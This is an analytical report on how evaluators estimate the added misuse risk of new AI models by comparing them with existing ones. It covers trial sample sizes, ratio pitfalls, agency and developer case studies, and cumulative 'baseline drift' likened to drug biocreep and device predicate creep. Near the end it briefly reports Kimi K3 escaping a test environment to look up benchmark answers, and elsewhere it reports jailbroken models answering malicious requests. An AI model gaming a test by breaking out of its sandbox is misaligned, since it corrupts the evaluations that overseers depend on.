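Replacing the internet with an existing model usually makes the expected difference smaller, and smaller differences are much harder to detect. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of people needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means that if the models were equally helpful, the trial would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

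| Comparison | Success rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| A against the internet | 25% and 10% | 97 |
| B against the internet | 28% and 10% | 71 |
| B against A | 28% and 25% | About 3,400 |

The last trial is so much larger because the number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. A gain of 3 points is a fifth of a gain of 15, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people. The success rates are also closer to 50%, where results vary more by chance, which raises the number by another 40%. The trial would need about 6,800 people in total, 44 times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited for what was then the largest public trial of its kind.

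*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes an even stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. At the same statistical power, that would raise the required sample sizes from 97 to about 165 and from 3,400 to almost 5,800.

The calculation also depends on guessing the success rates correctly. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of people with models to complete the core work, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of controls succeeded. To detect even a doubling of that rate with 80% power, they would have needed about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as they had.

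Evaluators need fewer people if they measure more than success or failure. Graders can score each attempt in detail, as Anthropic's did, or record how far people got and how long they took. On a graded score, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people per group. Evaluators can also give each person several short tasks, some with A and some with B, so that differences between people matter less. This is harder in a laboratory, because people who learn to grow cells with one model keep that skill when they switch to the other.

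### A three-group trial

Evaluators who want to know both the total uplift and the gain from upgrading can randomly divide people into three groups:

1. The first group has the internet and no AI model.
2. The second has the internet and the existing model, A.
3. The third has the internet and the new model, B.

All three groups do the same task in the same period, with the same time limit and blind grading, so evaluators can compare each pair directly instead of combining separate trials. The conclusions can differ greatly even when B's total uplift stays the same, as these invented success rates show.

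| Internet | A | B | B over the internet | B over A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 28% | 18 points | 3 points | Most of the help arrived with A |
| 10% | 11% | 28% | 18 points | 17 points | Almost all of the help is new with B |
| 60% | 95% | 97% | 37 points | 2 points | The task may be too easy to separate A from B |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points | The task may be too hard to show any help |

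A two-group trial of B against the internet would give the same result in the first two rows. A trial of B against A would find little difference in the first, third and fourth rows, but for different reasons.

The internet group is useful even to evaluators who care only about the upgrade from A to B. If people with A do much better than people with only the internet, the task can detect when a model helps, so a tie between A and B is more informative. The internet group also shows whether A still provides the uplift that earlier trials found.

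But adding a third group doesn't make a small upgrade easier to detect. With 97 people in each group, a trial of the first row would have an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage over the internet and a 91% chance of detecting B's, but only about an 8% chance of detecting B's advantage over A. Evaluators can improve that last chance by putting more people in the A and B groups and fewer in the internet group, since the differences between each model and the internet are larger. Anthropic divided participants this way, in groups of 6, 10 and 12, but all three groups were very small.

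With three groups, there are also three comparisons, and each could produce a false positive. If neither model helped at all, the chance that at least one comparison would look significant at the 5% level would be about 12%. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance which comparison matters most, or use a stricter threshold for all three.

Evaluators also have to keep the groups separate for the whole trial. If people in the internet group secretly used A, B's measured uplift would shrink, just as it would if their search results included AI answers. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends checking whether participants follow the rules and fixing the model versions at the start. If A were updated halfway through, it would be unclear which version the evaluators had compared with B.

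### Ceilings

Scores can't exceed 100%, so an easy task hides the difference between two good models. This is a bigger problem when the control group uses an existing model than when it uses the internet, because its scores are already closer to 100%. Automated tests have the same problem. On one long virology task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 out of 1 and Mythos Preview scored 0.94, yet the biologists with Mythos Preview made about a third fewer critical errors than those with Opus 4.6. The groups were small, so that gap could be partly luck, but the automated scores were so close to the maximum that they could hardly have shown it.

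When a task is too easy to show a difference between the groups, a harder one can help, but it is easy to make it too hard. In the laboratory trial, novices found growing cells easier than the researchers had expected, but the core work as a whole was so hard that few people in either group finished it. Measuring time helps with easy tasks because two groups can both succeed every time and still differ in speed. This allowed METR to express the advantage of Fable 5 as hours saved.

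### The participants' skill

Measured uplift depends as much on what people in the control group can already do as on what they can look up. Anthropic found that in chemistry, Mythos 5 helped people more if they knew more and were better at getting answers out of it. If this is common, a trial with novices may miss much of what an upgrade offers more capable users. For example, B might add 3 points over A for novices but 15 for biology students, who can tell when the model's advice is wrong.

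The result was different in the crop disease exercise, where three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the general teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, since general teams would take the top two places one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good. But with only six teams, the specialists could still have had a real advantage and been unlucky.

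Skill with AI also matters more when the control group has a model. Hong and colleagues trained all participants to use language models before dividing them into groups, so the training couldn't favour either group. Equal training may not be enough in a trial that compares a new model with an existing one, because many participants will have used the existing model or something like it for months and may need time to learn what the new one does differently. A short trial could then underestimate the gain from upgrading.

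None of these participants are real attackers. NIST notes that organisations may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's time, resources and specialist knowledge. An attacker who has spent a year learning to use the existing model might gain less from the new model than a volunteer does in an afternoon, or might be one of the few people able to exploit the new model fully.

### Ratios and percentage points

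Measuring uplift as a ratio instead of a difference in percentage points can reverse the ranking of two results. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3% on one task and from 40% to 60% on another, the first task has the larger ratio (3 versus 1.5) but the smaller difference (2 points versus 20). An evaluator who worries about any ratio above 2 would flag only the first task. But if 1,000 people tried each task, the model would produce 20 extra successes on the first and 200 on the second. The first task could matter more only if each success on it did much more harm.

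A strong control group also limits how large the ratio of success rates between the two groups can get. If 60% of controls succeed, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, however good the new model is. A threshold of 2 that makes sense when controls have only the internet may therefore be impossible to cross when they have a capable existing model. An evaluator who changes the baseline has to reconsider the threshold.

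Uplift measured as a ratio also depends on whether evaluators count successes or failures. The biologists made 1.5 times as many critical errors with Opus 4.6 as with Mythos Preview. But they avoided 13.7 of the 18 possible errors with Mythos Preview and 11.4 with Opus 4.6, a ratio of only 1.2. The difference is 2.3 errors by either count.

Some published uplift ratios compare odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) instead of success rates, which can make the uplift sound larger. *LLM Novice Uplift* describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" than controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% for controls and a little over 17% for novices with models, which is about 3.5 times as high, or a gain of about 12 points. The gap between the two ratios grows as success becomes more common. A rise from 50% to 80%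 has an odds ratio of 4, although people succeed only 1.6 times as often.

When few controls succeed, the results of one or two people can also change a ratio substantially. If two fewer controls had completed the core work in the laboratory trial, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.32, and models would have appeared to help instead of hinder. The difference in percentage points would have gone from −1.4 to +1.2, which shows much more clearly that the trial found no large effect in either direction.

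Risk may also rise by much less than uplift does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

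## How have evaluators used existing models for comparison?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so governments and companies have mostly compared new models with existing ones on automated tests. In a few cases they used the older model as evidence of how risky the new one was. More often they only ranked the models, and a ranking can't show whether any of them is dangerous.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three reference models

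In autumn 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. They compared it with three "reference models": the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They wanted to understand the new model's possible impact when several similar models were already available (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). GPT-4o and the older Sonnet had been public for months, so they also provided a reference point for real-world effects.

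US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these results:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving AI models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

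The US hacking test had only 40 challenges, so the 2.5-point gap was a single challenge, 13 solved against 14. The institutes warned that the smaller gaps might fall within the margin of error. In biology, the new model did about as well as the reference models on multiple-choice research questions, but usually much worse than human experts. With software tools, it beat both the reference models and the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

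The institutes had tuned their prompts and tools for the two versions of Sonnet, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. This makes the comparison cautious for a safety test, because if the new model only ties with models that had worse prompts, it is unlikely to be much stronger than they are. But a modest lead over GPT-4o may reflect only the tuning.

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. Their public summary doesn't name the best reference model for each test or describe how people had misused any of the three. GPT-4o and the older Sonnet would count as proxy models under NIST's 2025 description, but the institutes used them mainly to put scores in context.

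When US AISI and UK AISI later tested OpenAI's o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to their three older reference models. Keeping the older models was a good choice, because replacing them all would have made the results of the two evaluations hard to compare.

### Ranking Chinese models against American ones

In 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the president's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around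 safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The comparison therefore supported advice about whose models to use, but it couldn't show how much DeepSeek's models added to the risk of misuse. Weak hacking scores suggest a slightly lower risk and weak safeguards suggest a higher one, but a table showing which models are ahead doesn't combine the two.

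In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American models. Its next large evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, showed that such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's tests included some that developers couldn't have trained on, and it had committed to the whole set in advance, so it couldn't drop tests on which DeepSeek did well.

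To combine the tests into one score, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which came from exams for people. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

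The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model, which isn't quite true. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% at turning known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. On a set of hacking puzzles, it scored lower than GPT-5.5, 66% to 71%, though chance could explain that gap. An evaluator looking for a proxy for GPT-5.5 therefore needs the scores for each type of task.

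CAISI chose its reference for comparing costs more carefully than most evaluators do. It started with all American models, then removed those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, with 749 points. Anyone can check a rule like this, and evaluators could choose a reference for risk in the same way, by first removing the models that attackers can't get.

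The GLM-5.2 assessment came closest to a proxy comparison. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 at hacking. An evaluator could use that match to estimate how criminals would misuse GLM-5.2 from how they had misused Opus 4.6, but CAISI didn't. That estimate would have needed a large correction for access, since users can download GLM-5.2 but not Opus 4.6.

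To measure the American models' full ability, CAISI tested versions with their system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off. That is the right choice for a ranking, but the public can't get those versions, so they aren't what attackers already have. A weaker model that complies with a criminal's request may be more useful to them than a stronger one that blocks it. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved writing attacks.

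### Kimi K3 against two references

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and with the best American models. The British and American centres published it in July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights.

On the browser test, ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the test's most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

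In the press, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) compared Kimi K3's 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The comparison was accurate, but Kimi K3's weights were about to become public. For someone who wants a model to download and modify, GLM-5.2 was the better baseline, and Kimi K3 was a clear advance over it.

The assessment's text doesn't name the American models in its averages, so outsiders can't look up what else is known about them. GLM-5.2 is easier to check, but its reported score has changed. CAISI gave it 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and two weeks later the joint assessment gave it 24% without explaining the change. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion here, but a shift that size could decide a closer comparison, so evaluators should rerun the old model alongside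 the new one instead of copying its score from an earlier report.

### gpt-oss and the decision to publish weights

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models to help decide whether to release it. Gpt-oss is a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), so OpenAI studied what attackers could make the larger model do by fine-tuning it. The researchers trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They trained another on capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

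OpenAI compared the adapted versions of gpt-oss with o3, its strongest closed reasoning model at the time, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold for both biology and hacking. The adapted versions did worse than o3. OpenAI also compared them with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but wouldn't substantially advance it. The company said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

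OpenAI used o3 as evidence of gpt-oss's level of risk and the open models as a baseline. The comparison with o3 mattered more to OpenAI's argument, because similarity to models people could already download wouldn't have shown that gpt-oss was safe. Since o3 was below the threshold and the adapted gpt-oss was weaker than o3, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below the threshold too.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models was stricter than it needed to be. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, while the other models' scores mostly reflected their performance as released. An attacker could fine-tune those models too, so gpt-oss probably added even less risk than the scores suggest.

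OpenAI understood o3 far better than an outsider could understand a competitor's model, since it had built o3 and run the same tests on it. But its judgement that o3 was below the threshold rested largely on such tests, and it had warned early in 2025 that its models were close to the threshold for biology. Since gpt-oss was only somewhat weaker than o3, its margin below that threshold was limited. The gpt-oss evaluation is still the best of these examples of how to use existing models in a release decision, because the researchers tested what attackers could turn the model into and compared the result with a model that OpenAI had already judged against a fixed threshold.

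### Anthropic's last fully assessed model

Anthropic formerly used an older model to decide how much testing a new one needed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Under the second version, which took effect in October 2024, the company compared each new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. The new model needed a comprehensive assessment of its own in either of two situations:

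- It was "notably more capable" in automated tests of risky subjects, which Anthropic defined as a gain equivalent to at least four times as much "effective compute". This measure combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated.

If neither was true, Anthropic didn't have to test the model further.

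The rule required the reference model to have been through a full assessment, unlike most references in this section. Anthropic also had to compare new models with that one even if it had released others since, so several small gains could add up to a new assessment. The fourfold trigger is the rule's weak point because it depends on how far a model has moved from the reference, regardless of how close the reference was to being dangerous. A fourfold step might be harmless if the reference was far below any danger threshold, while a twofold step might be too much if it was just below one.

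The third version replaced this approach in February 2026. Anthropic lists version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that cover the safety of its models at the time of publication and assess the overall level of risk. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that developers don't need a new one for each release. Someone would still have to compare each new model with those already covered to decide whether it belongs in the category.

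The current policy also gives competitors' models a larger role. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. It now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, and that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. This makes it easier to justify a release by pointing to what others have released. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, if a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the Risk Report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, though their approval doesn't guarantee that the comparison is sound.

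Anthropic uses older models as a fixed baseline for one threshold, much as OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. A model crosses this threshold, which covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, if a well-funded team could use it to do what would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic says that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. GPT-4 was one of those models and is better studied than most, but its early trials included only written tasks, so they are poor evidence of what a team with millions of dollars could have done with it.

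Anthropic also uses its earlier models as evidence about newer ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that experience with prior models suggests the models covered are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning dangerous goals that show up across many situations and that testers have missed. This claim is about what a model might do on its own rather than how a person might misuse it, but the inference has the same form as a proxy comparison. It also has the same weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, because models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. A long run of well-behaved models is good evidence about the next one only if it differs from them about as much as they differed from each other. Besides this experience, Anthropic cites its training processes and its tests of the new models.

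### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking score

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The company had noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting security holes as training continued, so it removed security-related data from two stages of training before publishing the weights. It then tested the model in-house on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the program itself and a short hint, and has three attempts to write an attack that can run any code on the target (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

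K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks. The scores that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports for other models lead to opposite headlines:

| Reference | Reference's score | K3.1 Pro compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the filtering | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

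The filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's score compared with the unfiltered version. That comparison is a good way to measure what the filtering achieved, and few developers publish one. But it doesn't measure marginal risk, because nobody outside Moonshot ever had the unfiltered version, so attackers couldn't have used it. Someone who switches from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro gets a model that solves nearly two and a half times as many tasks. The filtering removed about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3, which would otherwise have been 57 points.

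The test also seems to be very small. All four scores are what a model would get by solving a whole number of tasks out of 21, namely 17, 19, 18 and 7. If there were 21 tasks, the filtering cost the model two of them, which could easily be luck, and K3.1 Pro was one task behind DeepSeek's model. Only the rise from 7 to 17 is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation. (The test could also have 42 tasks or some other multiple of 21, which would make the smaller gaps a little more reliable.)

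Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, so the most suitable reference is DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model. Taken at face value, the scores show that the filtering moved K3.1 Pro from slightly above V4.1-Flash to slightly below it, as Moonshot wanted. That would make the filtering more important than the 9.5-point change suggests, but a one-task lead is weak evidence for this.

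Moonshot's main argument for releasing K3.1 Pro was that it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders couldn't check this because the comparison relied on Moonshot's own benchmark. Even if the claim was true, an attacker banned by Anthropic or OpenAI would gain a great deal from a downloadable model that was three months behind.

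On 8 December, UK AISI published independent results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5 in June, about four months before K3.1 Pro. The institute concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held since July, when it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking.

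Measuring the gap in months makes a ranking more useful to defenders, who can estimate how long they have before a closed model's abilities become available without its safeguards. The institute is in effect using today's closed models as evidence about next year's open ones. The estimate would be too long if open-weight developers suddenly caught up. It is also an average over models, so it can't predict what a particular release will be good at.

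Z.ai responded differently to a similar situation, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws in source code, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). A developer that has roughly matched the best closed models can't argue, as Moonshot did, that it is safely behind them.

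Outsiders knew more about Kimi K3 than about K3.1 Pro's other references because of the joint assessment in July, but that assessment was preliminary and covered few tests. Constantin also reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Some of its scores on other tests may therefore be too high, which would make a successor's progress look smaller than it was.

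### Fine-tuned models and the models they came from

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls K3.1 Pro "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that Moonshot trained an existing model further. The company used substantially more computing power for the later stages of training. The rise from 33% to 81% happened without a new pretrained model. A developer therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model is about as safe as others built from the same pretrained model.

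Evaluators sometimes compare a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from. The two have the same architecture and pre-training data, so any difference in their scores comes from the extra training. If evaluators used a competitor's model as the reference, they couldn't separate the effect of that training from the many other differences between the models.

The pretrained model is hard to score fairly. Before further training, a model tends to continue a text instead of answering a question, so it may respond to an exam question by writing more exam questions. Suppose a pretrained model scores 20% on virology questions when the prompt contains no examples, and 45% when it contains several worked examples. A fine-tuned version scores 50%. The measured gain from fine-tuning is either 30 points or 5, depending on which pretrained score the evaluators use. The smaller figure is the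 better estimate of new ability, since the model could already do the rest with a good prompt. The larger figure may still matter for a novice who wouldn't know how to write such a prompt.

Refusals cause a similar error when the parent model is a finished chatbot. If the parent refuses half the questions and a fine-tuned version answers them all, the score can double even though the model has learned no biology. To measure what knowledge fine-tuning added, evaluators should compare the fine-tuned model with a version of the parent that doesn't refuse. That version is also the realistic baseline for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

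Whether the parent model is a sensible baseline for marginal risk depends on who has it. A company that fine-tunes its own unreleased model can learn a lot from comparing the two, but attackers can't use the parent, so the increase over the parent doesn't show how much risk releasing the new model would add. If the parent is already downloadable, attackers have it, and some of them could do the fine-tuning themselves.

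Unlike the usual comparison, the gpt-oss study tested versions of the model that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous and never planned to release. OpenAI used them as evidence about gpt-oss itself, because anyone who downloaded it could try to make something similar.

When someone fine-tunes another company's open model, the comparison should also account for what attackers could make themselves. Suppose a university group fine-tunes an open model on virology papers, and its score on laboratory troubleshooting rises from 40% to 60%. A well-funded attacker could have made the same model from the same papers, so the release saves that attacker perhaps a few weeks and some computing costs. A lone novice couldn't have, so the release gives the novice the full 20-point improvement. The group should compare its model with the original model when assessing the risk from novices, and with the original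 plus a reasonable amount of fine-tuning when assessing the risk from well-funded attackers.

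## Can a series of small increases hide a large rise in risk?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the one it came from shows what the latest round of training added. But if evaluators compare each new model only with the one before it, they may never see the combined effect of all the rounds. The risk they accept can then rise a little with each release, a problem called baseline drift.

In the invented example, 10% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with the internet alone and 25% succeed with model A. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 5 percentage points to its predecessor's success rate. Five models follow A, starting with B, and each adds 3 points.

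| Model | Success rate | Gain over predecessor | Ratio to predecessor | Gain over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | | | 15 points |
| B | 28% | 3 points | 1.12 | 18 points |
| C | 31% | 3 points | 1.11 | 21 points |
| D | 34% | 3 points | 1.10 | 24 points |
| E | 37% | 3 points | 1.09 | 27 points |
| F | 40% | 3 points | 1.08 | 30 points |

Every model passes and every measurement is correct, yet the gain over the internet doubles from 15 points to 30. An evaluator who looked only at the ratios might even think progress was slowing, because each 3-point increase is proportionally smaller than the last. If each model had added the full 5 points allowed, half of all novices would succeed with F.

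The table ignores sampling error, and how evaluators handle that error affects how fast risk can drift upward. Suppose a model passes only if its whole confidence interval lies below the non-inferiority margin of 5 points. Even with 3,700 people per group, a model that really adds 3 points to A's rate would pass only about half the time. But if a model passes whenever the trial finds no significant difference, a model that really adds 8 points to A's rate would pass more than half the time with 200 people per group.

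### Successive drug trials

Drug regulators have known about a similar problem, which researchers call "biocreep", since at least 1992, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was advising companies on how to avoid it. A drug that passes a non-inferiority trial may still be slightly worse than its comparator. If it then becomes the comparator for the next drug, and so on, the series could end with a drug that works no better than a placebo. The later trials wouldn't reveal this because they don't include a placebo group.

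Biocreep seems to be rare in practice. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) covers applications for new drugs from 2002 to 2009. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had approved 18 drugs on the basis of non-inferiority trials, most often with a margin of 10%, and saw no evidence of biocreep among them. The FDA had reviewed the trials to make sure the drugs beat a placebo. Officials also said that companies would most likely keep the same comparator in later trials unless a newer drug proved superior, which would keep the standard from falling. But 18 drugs in eight years is a small sample for a problem that takes several generations of drugs to appear.

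Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated much longer series. Each began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, followed by ten trials in which a new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's effect. They ran 1,000 series for each set of assumptions and counted how many led to the approval of an ineffective drug, meaning one that was at best barely better than a placebo.

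When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, at most 6% of series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. The figure rose to as much as 16% when the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily, from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. With larger trials, the rate was lower but still reached 10%. It also depended on the quality of the new drugs. In one setting, the rate was zero when the new drugs were on average a little worse than the first drug, but 23% when they were on average a little worse than whatever drug was the standard at the time.

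The series that went wrong also tended to start with a trial that overestimated the first drug's effect, which made every later drug look better than it was. The equivalent in misuse evaluation would be an early trial that underestimates the uplift from model A. Evaluators who added later gains to that figure would underestimate the uplift from models B through F too.

Worse treatments pass non-inferiority trials more often when more of the candidates are worse. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, studied the margins in 174 real trials. If 69% of new treatments were worse than the old ones, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have a 56% chance of being worse. That assumption may be too pessimistic, since they also cite two reviews in which new treatments were on average about as good as the old ones.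 Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, found a positive average effect and concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average".

Careless trials make it easier to miss an increase in risk. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse treatment can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. Participants in an AI trial can switch by opening the other group's tool in a browser tab.

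### Chains of medical devices

Medical device regulation is a more worrying precedent. Most regulated devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, so a chain of comparisons can go back to devices from before 1976.

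Lefkovich and Rothenberg explain in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023) that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. If the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be dangerous in the same way. Small changes in materials, power sources or uses can also accumulate until a device has little in common with the one that researchers originally tested, a process called "predicate creep".

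The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, is one of the best-known cases of small increases hiding a large rise in risk. It combined three features that had appeared separately in earlier devices, and went on sale without clinical testing of the combination. It later had to come off the market because it shed particles. An AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing a model's knowledge of biology with one baseline and its use of laboratory software with another. Each comparison might be reassuring even if no earlier model had both abilities.

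The chains often contain very little clinical evidence. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite a study of the ancestry of surgical robots in which 7.3% of clearances came with clinical data. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices and found no public clinical data for any of them.

The best available measure of harm is the recall rate. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% had had a recall in one of the FDA's two most serious classes. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found a recall rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023. Only 11 of the 3,194 devices had a recall in the most serious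 class, Class I, which indicates a high probability of serious harm or death.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). In its draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, the FDA favours predicates without design-related recalls, but it has listed the guidance as "under construction".

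None of these figures isolates the effect of drift. A manufacturer may recall a device because of a fault in the factory, and a close copy of a flawed device can have the same flaw without any drift. The recall rate of 11.4% is also hard to interpret without the rate for similar devices that had full clinical trials. The 510(k) evidence therefore supports checking the starting model's own risk more than it supports any estimate of how often small steps add up to a disaster.

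### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drift is more likely in AI than in medicine. Because drug companies want their drugs to work, new treatments are often as good as old ones, and improvements can offset declines. AI companies want their models to be more capable, and a model that gets better at biology or programming tends to become more useful to attackers too. Unless filtering or safeguards prevent it, most new models in a series will therefore be more dangerous than the one before.

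AI also violates the assumption that mattered most in the simulations, that the comparator's effect stays the same. Users keep finding better prompts and tools, so model A may help novices more in its third year than it did in the original trial. The comparison between A and B could still be correct even if the old figure for A's uplift over the internet is now much too low.

New AI models also follow one another faster than new devices do. On average, the newest predicate that a device's manufacturer cited was 3.6 years old, so five generations at that pace would take 18 years. An AI company can release five models in a year or two, before anyone has had time to learn much about the first.

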